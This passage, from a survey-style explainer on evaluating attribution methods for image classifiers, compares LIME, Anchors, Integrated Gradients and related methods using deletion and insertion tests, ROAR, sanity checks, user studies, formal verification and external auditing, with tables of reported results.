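| Zhang and McMillan | ResNet-50 | Zeros | 0.089 |
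| Schinagl and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Average over black, grey and blur | 0.369 |
| Møller and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.397 |
| Møller and colleagues | ViT | Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.456 |

("Zeros" can mean black or the dataset's average colour, depending on whether the software rescales the pixels first.)

The first figure, for a black baseline, is about what a random map would score, whereas averaging over 16 noise baselines gives 0.368. A random map would not score zero in the tests by Møller and colleagues, because they use a different replacement for each curve. A blurred photograph still shows much of the object, so even a random map begins the insertion test with a higher score.

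The studies also disagree about deletion on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients clearly beat RISE in Zhang and McMillan's tests. But RISE did better when Møller and colleagues measured how much of the image they had to replace with zeros before the label changed, which was 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. One possible reason is that networks with the same name can come from different training runs, some of which make a network more tolerant of masked pixels. The ranking also depends on the network. On insertion minus deletion, RISE scored higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 (0.568 to 0.397) but lower on the vision transformer (0.336 to 0.456).

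These four comparisons leave out LIME, but *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes it, using 1,000 altered copies and 80 superpixels. Pixel flipping is closely related to deletion, and the pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object.

| Method | Pixel flipping, first version (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, second version (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
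|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.37 | 5.99 | 0.926 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 6.27 | 5.83 | 0.635 |
| Plain gradient | 6.33 | 5.91 | 0.556 |

LIME found the object far more often in the pointing game, and the gap is much too large to be chance. A superpixel usually covers a recognisable part of the object, while the top pixel of an Integrated Gradients map can be an isolated speck. However, flipping LIME's top pixels lowered the score slightly less than flipping the plain gradient's. The differences in pixel flipping are small, and LIME's first figure lies within the uncertainty range for Integrated Gradients.

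Few of these tables include a random map, although one would make the other scores much easier to judge. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) includes one in a test on tissue slides from two types of lung cancer. Higher scores are better. On one type, Integrated Gradients scored 0.162 and the random map 0.147, a negligible difference given the standard deviation of 0.131. On the other type, Integrated Gradients scored 0.396 and the random map 0.200. An average over both types would have hidden that the method was hardly better than chance on the first.

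### Training a network to get good scores

If deletion and insertion measured faithfulness, the best explanation method would be one that optimises them directly. Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, does this with a second network that ranks the pixels using the classifier's internal representations. During training, Ra-NEM draws a random number k, keeps the top k pixels, replaces the rest and measures the probability the classifier still gives the original label. Because k is random, the average over many draws estimates the area under the whole curve. Each pixel is either kept or replaced, so this step has no useful gradient, and Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation of it to train the second network.

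Ra-NEM's insertion-minus-deletion score averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three networks but only fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. A trained network has to predict the ranking for a new photograph without testing it, and sometimes predicts badly.

The training goal also assumes that one ranking of pixels can be right at every size. Møller and colleagues call this monotonicity: the best set of n pixels is always contained in the best set of n + 1. They concede that this is probably unrealistic for many models. Suppose region A alone gives a score of 0.6, regions B and C together give 1, and B and C each give 0 alone. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gets both right. Any method that shows a single heat map has this problem.

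Schinagl and colleagues train a similar network, AHA, but rank grid cells during training. They warn that optimising single pixels would let the network exploit the classifier's weaknesses. On ViT-B/16 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, AHA scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients. Three further optimisation steps on each image improved AHA's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

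### High scores through a different route

Zhang and McMillan show that an optimiser can exploit those weaknesses. For each photograph, their procedure adjusts five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to raise the score of the predicted class as far as possible. It then averages the masks to rank the pixels. Although the resulting maps were fragmented and noisy, they reached insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, while no established method exceeded 0.487 on VGG16 or 0.566 on ResNet-50.

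To see where the high scores came from, they looked inside the network. For each photograph, they switched off channels (groups of units that respond to the same feature) in a late layer, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had fallen by half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with the network intact.

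A low ρ means that the partly restored images depend on the same features as the photograph. Established methods had values between about 0.34 and 0.46. The optimised maps had values of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50, so they kept most of their score without the features that supported the original prediction. When the researchers switched off the same number of random channels on VGG16, ρ stayed near 0.995 for every method, so the number of channels alone does not explain the lower values.

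They call this pathway rerouting. The network reaches the same label on the masked image by a different internal route, and neither deletion nor insertion measures which route it took. In a second test, which shows the effect more clearly, they ran the optimiser on an entirely black image, which contains nothing to explain. To make the network predict some other class, the optimiser could only choose which pixels to keep and which to replace with a constant colour. This amounts to drawing a two-tone pattern. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of trials.

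The deletion scores were some sign of the problem, since the optimised maps did worse on deletion than nearly every other method. The remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal value further from its value on the original photograph. Its strictest form cut the rate on black images to 0.1% and lowered ρ to 0.36 on VGG16 and 0.42 on ResNet-50. The insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590 respectively, still above those of the established methods.

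Integrated Gradients had a ρ of 0.357 on VGG16 and 0.335 on ResNet-50. These are good values, but they are ratios of very small areas, since its insertion scores were only 0.098 and 0.154. The study didn't test LIME. Another problem with ρ is that switching channels off can create internal states that the network never has on real photographs, just as masking can create unrealistic images. On a vision transformer, where the researchers hid patches instead of channels, the optimised maps had a ratio of 0.453, and two ordinary methods had slightly higher ratios. Zhang and McMillan therefore say that their measures can rank methods but can't certify one.

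Rerouting is a greater concern for methods that optimise for the test than for LIME or Integrated Gradients, which do not use its result. Running the black-image test on Ra-NEM and AHA would show whether training on many images, or ranking grid cells, is enough to prevent rerouting.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The method replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the pixels the map ranked highest must have been useful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods performed close to random rankings.

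Any credible ROAR result includes a random map as the natural baseline. A blank map would be a worse baseline because, with ties broken by position, it would remove the same strip from every image, and in most photographs that strip doesn't touch the object.

The new network may use different evidence from the original, so ROAR tests whether the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacks. Suppose the original detector needs all three regions of a shape, and each training image contains either the whole shape or none of it. If a map correctly ranks these three regions highest and ROAR removes only the first, the new network learns the task from the other two and accuracy doesn't fall. The removed region would then seem unimportant, although the original detector can't work without it.

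The opposite error occurs when the shape of the removed area reveals the class. If a map traces the outline of each bird, replacing the top pixels leaves bird-shaped holes, and the new network can learn to recognise the holes. ROAD fills the removed pixels more smoothly, partly in response to problems with fixed replacement colours, and needs no retraining. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Testing three methods at five removal levels with five training runs each would require training 75 networks.

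### Randomising the network's weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues used this as a sanity check in 2018, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the new maps with the originals. Some popular methods produced much the same map either way, which means they respond to the image and not to what the network has learned.

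Møller and colleagues ran a recent version of the test on 100 ImageNet photographs, measuring the rank correlation between each map and its counterpart from a randomised network. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.016, Ra-NEM 0.051 and RISE −0.017, all close to the ideal value of zero. NEMt, a predecessor of Ra-NEM, did less well, averaging 0.186.

Passing this check is weak evidence of a map's quality. A map of fresh random numbers passes because its expected correlation is zero. A blank map stays blank whatever the weights are, so it fails if the software can compute a correlation for it. The result can also depend on whether the comparison uses signed or absolute values. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute values even in a random network, and the map may still resemble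 the photograph.

In a related check, the network stays the same but the map is computed for a different class. Kavak and Wachinger compared each map with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Similarity between classes | Pointing game | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (ResNet-50 only) | 0.9999 | 0.785 | −0.003 |
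| Guided Backprop (ResNet-50 only) | 0.980 | 0.837 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.612 | 0.709 | 0.024 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.400 | 0.851 | 0.207 |

Deconvolution and Guided Backprop, two older methods that send a modified signal backwards through the network, gave nearly the same map for every class. They still beat Integrated Gradients with a black baseline in the pointing game, because outlining the main object is usually enough to do well in it. The last column shows whether replacing a random set of pixels lowers the score more when their attributions add up to more. A random map averages zero on this measure, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did only slightly better than chance.

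Very low similarity between the maps for different classes isn't a goal in itself. Random maps would have it too, and the maps for two breeds of dog may well be similar because the network uses the muzzle to recognize both.

### Images and models with a known answer

The pointing game and similar localization measures treat the object's outline as the correct answer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that nobody has annotated which evidence a network uses, and that this evidence may lie outside the object. A faithful map of the husky classifier from the first section would highlight snow and fail the pointing game every time. If the object fills 30% of the image, a random map would pass about 30% of the time.

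Some measures of location first turn the map into a highlighted area by keeping only its highest values, such as the top 5%, and the choice of cutoff can change how methods rank. On images of skin lesions, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that LIME kept its rank at every cutoff, unlike gradient-based methods, and attributed this to LIME giving all the pixels in a superpixel the same value. That makes LIME's scores easier to reproduce but not more accurate.

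Artificial images allow a more precise definition of the correct attribution. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes CLEVR-XAI, a set of realistic computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each question comes with a mask of the relevant objects. A network that answers a question correctly has probably used those objects, though it may have found a shortcut.

Planting a known clue, such as a watermark, makes it more certain what the network uses, but watermarks also tend to stand out visually. *Feature salience* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients and four other methods to images with and without watermarks, and to darkened and brightened images. For comparison, it included two maps that ignore the network, one of them from a simple edge filter. The paper concludes that explanations follow the visual prominence of features more than their usefulness for the task. A method can therefore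 highlight a planted watermark because it stands out rather than because the network uses it. A fair test needs a second network for which the watermark is useless, and a good map should highlight the watermark only for the first network.

An attribution map can be checked with certainty only against a model whose workings are fully known, such as the shape detector. Integrated Gradients on the smooth version and LIME with enough copies each place all three shape regions in the top three of the ten, whereas a random ranking would place an average of 0.9 there. Failure on such a simple model is a serious warning about a method, but success is less informative because real networks combine far more features in less orderly ways.

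### Can standard settings settle which map is right?

Researchers who build and compare attribution methods generally treat deletion and insertion as imperfect but usable. Schinagl and colleagues call them proxies with known shortcomings and average over three replacements. Møller and colleagues use a different replacement for each curve. On one network, they found that three methods kept their order when they changed the replacement to noise, zeros or blur. That check is too small to outweigh the results of Picard and colleagues, who compared many more methods and replacements. Picard and colleagues also tested insertion minus deletion, which other researchers had proposed as a stable alternative, and found that its rankings still changed with the replacement.

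In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight common tests in the same mathematical form and found that they check different claims. Some check whether the highlighted features are enough to support the label, others whether the label depends on them, and a third group whether the attributions predict the size of each change in the score. A heat map doesn't specify which of these claims it makes, so two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders even if both tests work perfectly.

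For example, suppose an image has four regions, and a detector outputs 1 if regions 1 and 2 are both intact or if regions 3 and 4 are both intact.

| Order of the regions | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random, on average | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Regions 1 and 2 are sufficient for the label, so the first order scores better on insertion. Removing regions 1 and 3 breaks both pairs, so the second order scores better on deletion. Each order scores worse than random on the other test, and the difference is 0.25 for every possible order. No choice of replacement for the removed regions can resolve this conflict, because the detector is exact and black regions don't cause it to make errors.

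Tests of how well attributions predict the size of a change can disagree with deletion and insertion. One such test, infidelity, takes the squared error between the predicted and actual changes. If removing a region lowers the score by 1, a blank map predicts 0 and has an error of 1. A map with the correct order but values three times too large predicts 3 and has an error of 4, so infidelity rates it worse than the blank map. Deletion and insertion would give it the best possible score because its order is correct.

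Shanklin and colleagues still see value in measuring faithfulness, because a test can give a definite answer once someone has decided what an explanation should claim, which changes to the input are relevant and how to combine the results. Insertion tests whether a highlighted patch is enough for the label, while deletion tests whether the network can do without it. Standard settings are useful because they prevent researchers from picking the replacement that suits their method, but users still have to decide which of the two questions they are asking.

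## Can a rule, a linear fit and a pixel map be judged by the same test?

Precision and coverage measure the quality of an Anchors rule, R² measures that of a LIME linear fit, and completeness and deletion curves measure that of an Integrated Gradients pixel map. Each measure favours its own method, even when all three methods are right. On the shape detector with three shape regions out of ten, all three methods pick out the correct regions, but none does well in every column of the next table.

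| Output | Precision with the top three regions kept | R² as a linear model | Sum of the values (true score difference: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| LIME, large bandwidth | 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients, smooth detector | 1 | −0.90 | 1 |

LIME gives each shape region a weight of 0.25, so the weights add up to 0.75, which is 0.25 short of the score difference. Integrated Gradients gives each shape region 1/3. Read as a linear model, this map predicts a score of 2/3 for every copy that keeps two of the three regions, but the detector outputs 0 on all of them. Its R² is negative, so predicting the average score for every copy would be more accurate. A rule has no numbers to add up or fit, which is why Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a boundary case in their survey of attribution methods.

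The deletion and insertion tests need a complete ranking of the regions, and a rule doesn't provide one. For example, a detector might output 1 if region 1 is intact or if regions 2 and 3 are both intact, in an image with ten regions. The best anchor contains only region 1 and has a precision of 1. If the deletion test removes region 1 first and the other nine in arbitrary order, the score can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, depending on how soon the test removes region 2 or 3. The order in which the Anchors search added regions to the rule wouldn't help, because it doesn't rank the regions outside the rule.

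### What each conversion loses

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested Anchors and LIME on a text classifier with the same logic as this detector. The classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good", while LIME gave weight to all three words, with the most on "good". On the image version, LIME's weights at large bandwidth are 0.75 for region 1 and 0.25 each for regions 2 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 on a smooth version. None of these answers is wrong, because region 1 is enough for the label and the other two matter when region 1 is missing.

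Lopardo and Garreau compared the methods by taking as many of LIME's top-ranked words as there were words in the anchor. They then compared each set with the same number of words that contributed most to a logistic classifier's score. Anchors had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews, and LIME did better. But the reference set consisted of the largest contributions, which LIME estimates, whereas an anchor only has to be sufficient for the prediction.

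Cutting LIME's explanation to the same number of regions as the anchor can also hide a difference between them. The anchor for the three-region detector has one region, so LIME keeps only region 1 and the two methods agree perfectly. If LIME keeps all its positive weights, the Jaccard index falls to 1/3.

Another option is to keep an equal area of the image. If the anchor covers 30% of the photograph, the tester keeps the superpixels with the highest LIME weights up to 30%, keeps the top 30% of pixels from Integrated Gradients, and measures each output's precision by how often the label stays the same when the rest of the image changes. This conversion discards all negative weights and the size of the positive ones, and superpixels of unequal size rarely add up to exactly 30%. The top pixels from Integrated Gradients may also be scattered specks that no network would recognise on a masked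 background. Anchors has a clear advantage in this test because its search optimises precision and its rule sets the area. An empty rule would set the area to zero, leaving nothing to compare.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* proposes a single error measure, the relevance error, for both rules and weights. For a rule, it is one minus the precision. For a set of weights, it is the average error from assuming that the classifier's output is unchanged on every altered input whose weighted total equals the original's. The paper contrasts this with the fidelity error, which is the average squared gap between the outputs of the linear model and the classifier over all altered inputs.

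These two errors can differ widely, as they do for the detector with eight shape regions out of 20. An output of "shape" counts as +1 and "no shape" as −1, and each region counts as +1 if intact and −1 if masked. If each shape region has a weight of 1/8, the weighted total is 1 only when all eight are intact, so the relevance error is 0. The fidelity error, which the paper divides by four to put it on the same scale, is 0.28. LIME's surrogate reduces the fidelity error to 0.004 by predicting "no shape" almost everywhere, even on the original image. The paper's experiments show a similar pattern. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error because it didn't have to reproduce the original prediction, but the paper's own methods, which must reproduce it, consistently had lower relevance error.

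For weights that reproduce the original prediction, the paper proves a bound that can be written as

relevance error ≤ fidelity error / (1 − q)ᵏ,

where k is the number of features with non-zero weights and q is the chance that an altered input changes any given feature. The denominator is the coverage of a rule with k features. With fair coin tosses and five features, it is 1/32, so even a fidelity error of 0.05 guarantees nothing. If q is 0.05, the relevance error can be at most 1.3 times the fidelity error. A good fit is therefore evidence of a good rule only when the copies stay close to the original, which LIME's half-masked images don't.

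The relevance error still can't score a full pixel map fairly. If every pixel has a different non-zero value, hardly any altered image has the same total as the original, so the error is close to zero for the same trivial reason that a whole-image rule has perfect precision. Someone has to limit the number of features first, which brings back the problem of choosing a cutoff.

### How far LIME and Integrated Gradients agree

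LIME and Integrated Gradients are easier to compare with each other, because adding up the pixel values within each superpixel gives both methods one signed number per superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui showed why these numbers should be similar for smooth classifiers. They start from LIME's weight for superpixel j when the classifier is linear:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

summed over the pixels u in the superpixel. As before, λᵤ is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, ξᵤ the pixel's original value and ξ̄ᵤ its replacement.

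A network isn't linear, so the next step is to find a linear function that approximates it between the replacement image and the photograph. The gradient at the photograph is a poor choice because the score may be flat there. Garreau and Mardaoui use the average gradient along the straight line instead:

gᵤ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵤ (ξ̄ + α(ξ − ξ̄)) dα.

The approximation is then

f(x) ≈ f(ξ̄) + Σᵤ gᵤ (xᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ).

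It is exact at the replacement image, where the sum is zero, and at the photograph, because of completeness. Substituting gᵤ for λᵤ in the first formula gives

βⱼ ≈ Σ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ) gᵤ.

LIME's weight for a superpixel is roughly the sum of the Integrated Gradients values of its pixels, with LIME's replacement image as the baseline.

The weak point is that LIME's copies don't lie on the straight line. They keep some superpixels intact and mask others completely, and the linear approximation may be far off for them. For the detector with eight shape regions, the approximation predicts weights of 0.125, while LIME's are 0.0078, although both methods rank the same eight regions first.

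Garreau and Mardaoui found much the same on trained networks. The values were quite different, but the highest-ranked superpixels overlapped. The next table adds five networks to the two mentioned in the cost section.

| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top five | Jaccard index, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
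| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For InceptionV3, 0.35 is far above the 0.05 expected by chance, but the two still disagreed on about half of the highlighted area. Where they disagreed, they often chose superpixels that were close together in the image.

The 0.99 is not very impressive. The network with one hidden layer labelled only 35% of images correctly and is probably close to linear, and the two methods must agree on a linear network. Chance agreement must also be higher than 0.05, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and the experiment used wider superpixels for them. With 15 superpixels, for example, it would be about 0.21.

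Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients doesn't prove that either is right, because they share some errors. In this experiment they also used the same replacement image, so both give zero to a superpixel that matches its own average colour. Neither method can tell the detector that needs all eight regions from the one that needs any single region, so their perfect agreement on both doesn't help a user find out which detector produced the label. Garreau and Mardaoui note that they didn't evaluate the summed gradients as explanations.

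Disagreement between methods doesn't prove an error. On a random forest, for example, Integrated Gradients returns a blank map, while LIME may work normally. If Integrated Gradients used the more usual black baseline, the two methods would also measure different changes to the image, and their explanations would probably overlap less.

### Testing whether people can use the explanations

A user study can avoid the format problem by testing what people learn from an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the four tasks used tables, one about incomes and one about reoffending. The other two each used a single picture and a visual question answering system, which answers written questions about a picture.

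In the table tasks, the students first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation from LIME or Anchors, and later two. Before and after each round, they tried to predict the model's output on ten new cases. In the picture tasks, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. They were told to answer only if very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. Perceived coverage is the share of cases they answered, and precision is the share of those answers that matched the model. The next table gives the results with no explanation, with one from LIME and with one from Anchors, in that order.

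| Task | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 68.3 / 100.0 | 79.6 / 89.2 / 43.1 | 29.8 / 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Reoffending | 83.1 / 98.1 / 97.8 | 63.5 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 35.7 / 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Questions, first picture | 61.5 / 57.5 / 93.0 | 39.8 / 71.5 / 31.9 | 18.7 / 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Questions, second picture | 68.4 / 76.3 / 98.9 | 30.8 / 54.2 / 27.3 | 13.9 / 11.1 / 3.7 |

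Students with an anchor were faster in every task and were rarely wrong when they answered. On the first picture, a LIME explanation made students less precise than no explanation did, but nearly doubled the share of questions they thought they could answer. This is good evidence for the claim behind Anchors that people can't tell how far a linear explanation applies.

But the students with anchors also answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases they got right. On the income task, this is 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors, and LIME is ahead on the other three tasks too. However, students got about 28% of all income cases wrong with LIME and none wrong with Anchors. Which method is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

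When the students saw a second explanation, precision on the income task rose to 89.9% with LIME and fell to 87.4% with Anchors. On the reoffending task, it fell to 72.9% with LIME and stayed high with Anchors, at 95.8%. Changes this large suggest that the results depend a good deal on which explanations the students happened to see. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred Anchors.

The study doesn't settle the matter for image classifiers because none of its anchors consisted of image regions. In the picture tasks, the anchors were made of words from the question. One rule was that any question containing "What" gets the answer "dog", which a student can easily apply to a new question about the same picture. Rules about image regions don't carry over to other photographs, so the advantage the study measured mostly disappears. The study also left out Integrated Gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues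 suggest that LIME may be preferable near the decision boundary, where anchors tend to be long.

### Checking explanations with logic

Formal verification can prove whether an explanation is correct, rather than estimate this from samples. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* translates boosted decision trees into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any possible input satisfies an explanation but gets a different label. If one exists, the explanation is incorrect. In the paper's example, an animal classifier labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explains the label with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", but a toad in the same dataset also satisfies the rule, and the model labels it an amphibian.

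They checked an explanation for every distinct case in five tabular datasets. For comparison, they computed rules that guarantee the label but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped.

| Dataset | LIME incorrect | Anchors incorrect | Average conditions: Anchors | Average conditions: guaranteed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
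| Reoffending | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (risk scores for defendants) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well only on loans, where a guaranteed rule needs hardly any more conditions than an ordinary anchor. On German credit, a guaranteed rule needs four times as many conditions as an ordinary anchor.

Even a rule with a precision of 0.999 fails this test, so these figures don't show that the anchors miss their 95% target. The solver also checks every combination of feature values, including many that no real person has. LIME's top features aren't meant to guarantee anything, so the researchers had to convert LIME's weights into a rule to check them. The test therefore measures the conversion as well as the method.

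Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, used formal verification to explain image networks' predictions. Their method goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that affect the score least. For each pixel, a verifier tries to prove that no change of up to ε to this pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation can alter the label. If the proof succeeds, the method leaves this pixel out too. Otherwise, it keeps the pixel in the explanation. Wu, Wu and Barrett compared the results with Anchors and LIME on MNIST digits and photographs of German traffic signs.

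| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

VeriX's explanations were smaller than those from Anchors and LIME but took far longer to compute. Part of the size difference comes from the format, since Anchors and LIME select whole superpixels. An anchor covered 63% of the average digit.

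Wu and colleagues also tested 100 anchors per dataset by overlaying the rest of each image with other images. An anchor passed only if the label stayed the same under every overlay.

| Overlays per image | Digits: anchors that passed | Signs: anchors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

This test is much stricter than Anchors' own, so the result is less damning than it looks. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 survives ten independent overlays 60% of the time and 100 overlays less than 1% of the time. The 37 digit anchors that survived 1,000 overlays must have had precisions of around 0.999 or more, far above the usual threshold.

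VeriX's own score of 100% comes from a different, much easier test. Its proof covers changes of up to 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for signs, but not replacing the background with another picture. The comparison left out Integrated Gradients, and it didn't test LIME's explanations with overlays because LIME isn't designed mainly for robustness.

A verified explanation can also be empty, if no change of up to ε alters the label, or trivially the whole image, if every pixel matters. Suppose the shape detector's brightness threshold is 0.5 and every region is fully lit. Changes of up to 5% can't darken any region below the threshold, so the verified explanation is empty even though the detector depends on three regions. With changes of up to 100%, the explanation is exactly the pixels of the shape.

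A network's training strongly affects how often this happens. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX, and counted the digits that no 5% change could relabel. These made up 4% of correctly classified digits for an ordinary network and 52.3% for one trained to resist small malicious changes. The paper's average explanation sizes exclude these digits. For the ordinary network, the remaining explanations averaged 177 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong, so a long explanation can be a useful warning that the label is wrong. Long anchors near the decision boundary are probably a similar warning.

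VeriX+ cut the average explanation time for a convolutional digit network from 439 to 42 seconds. But *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its improved algorithm still needs about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters. Those networks were trained to be easy to verify, unlike Inception-V3, which has about 24 million parameters. The paper also relaxes the definition of a verified explanation to allow for pixels whose effect the verifier can't determine.

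A verified explanation isn't necessarily the only one or the shortest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which also computes provable explanations for neural networks, calls a sufficient set minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. The detector that needs either region 1 or both regions 2 and 3 has two minimal sets of different sizes, and which one the algorithm finds depends on the region it tries to remove first. When VeriX went through the digits' pixels in random order, its explanations grew from 181 to 294 pixels.

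### Auditing explanations from outside

Anyone who can run the classifier can check an anchor by drawing fresh altered copies. A thousand copies are enough to measure a precision of 0.95 to within about 1.4 percentage points. An applicant rejected by a company's model can't run the model, and has to take the company's explanation on trust.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether people who receive explanations could check them by pooling what they had received. In their setup, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. For Anchors, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the simple classifier always gives the same label. The auditor sees randomly drawn inputs with their labels and explanations, but can't choose inputs or look inside the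 model. From these, the auditor tries to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model on more than a chosen share of their region.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor with enough data can succeed, and that the number of inputs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region. This may be practical for tabular data. A rule that covers 4.8% of cases, the average for one of the models in the 2018 Anchors paper, would apply to about 48 of 1,000 pooled cases.

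With many dimensions, the regions can become far too small to test with pooled data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres, where the middle sphere has one label and the inner and outer spheres have the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, that fraction is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that image explanations have the same problem. The altered copies that satisfy an image anchor are pasted-together pictures, and almost no real photograph is among them, so pooling photographs would never test the rule.

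The argument applies directly to Anchors, whose rules define a region. LIME doesn't specify where its surrogate applies, so an auditor would have to choose the region. The argument fits Integrated Gradients worst, because its values describe a path to a distant baseline and make no prediction about nearby images. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which someone chooses the model and the explanations to defeat the auditor. A company that wanted to mislead people could do this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

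*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) later supported this result. It studies how much data is needed to learn the average label in each point's neighbourhood, which for an anchor means learning its precision. It finds the same obstacle when many points have neighbourhoods that don't contain one another, because data about one then reveals little about the rest.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user could conclude even from an explanation known to be correct. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone does not. Anchors are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A rule with a precision of 0.97 allows other predictions in 3% of its region, and a deep enough tree can place that 3% around any finite set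 of inputs the user cares about. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and many of these negative results also apply to explanations derived from gradients.

Both kinds of explanation become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow tree or a function with small gradients and little curvature. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing such facts about the model alongside its explanations. They proved their results for tabular data and left images to future work, but they note that image networks trained to resist small malicious changes tend to have gradients that people find easier to interpret.
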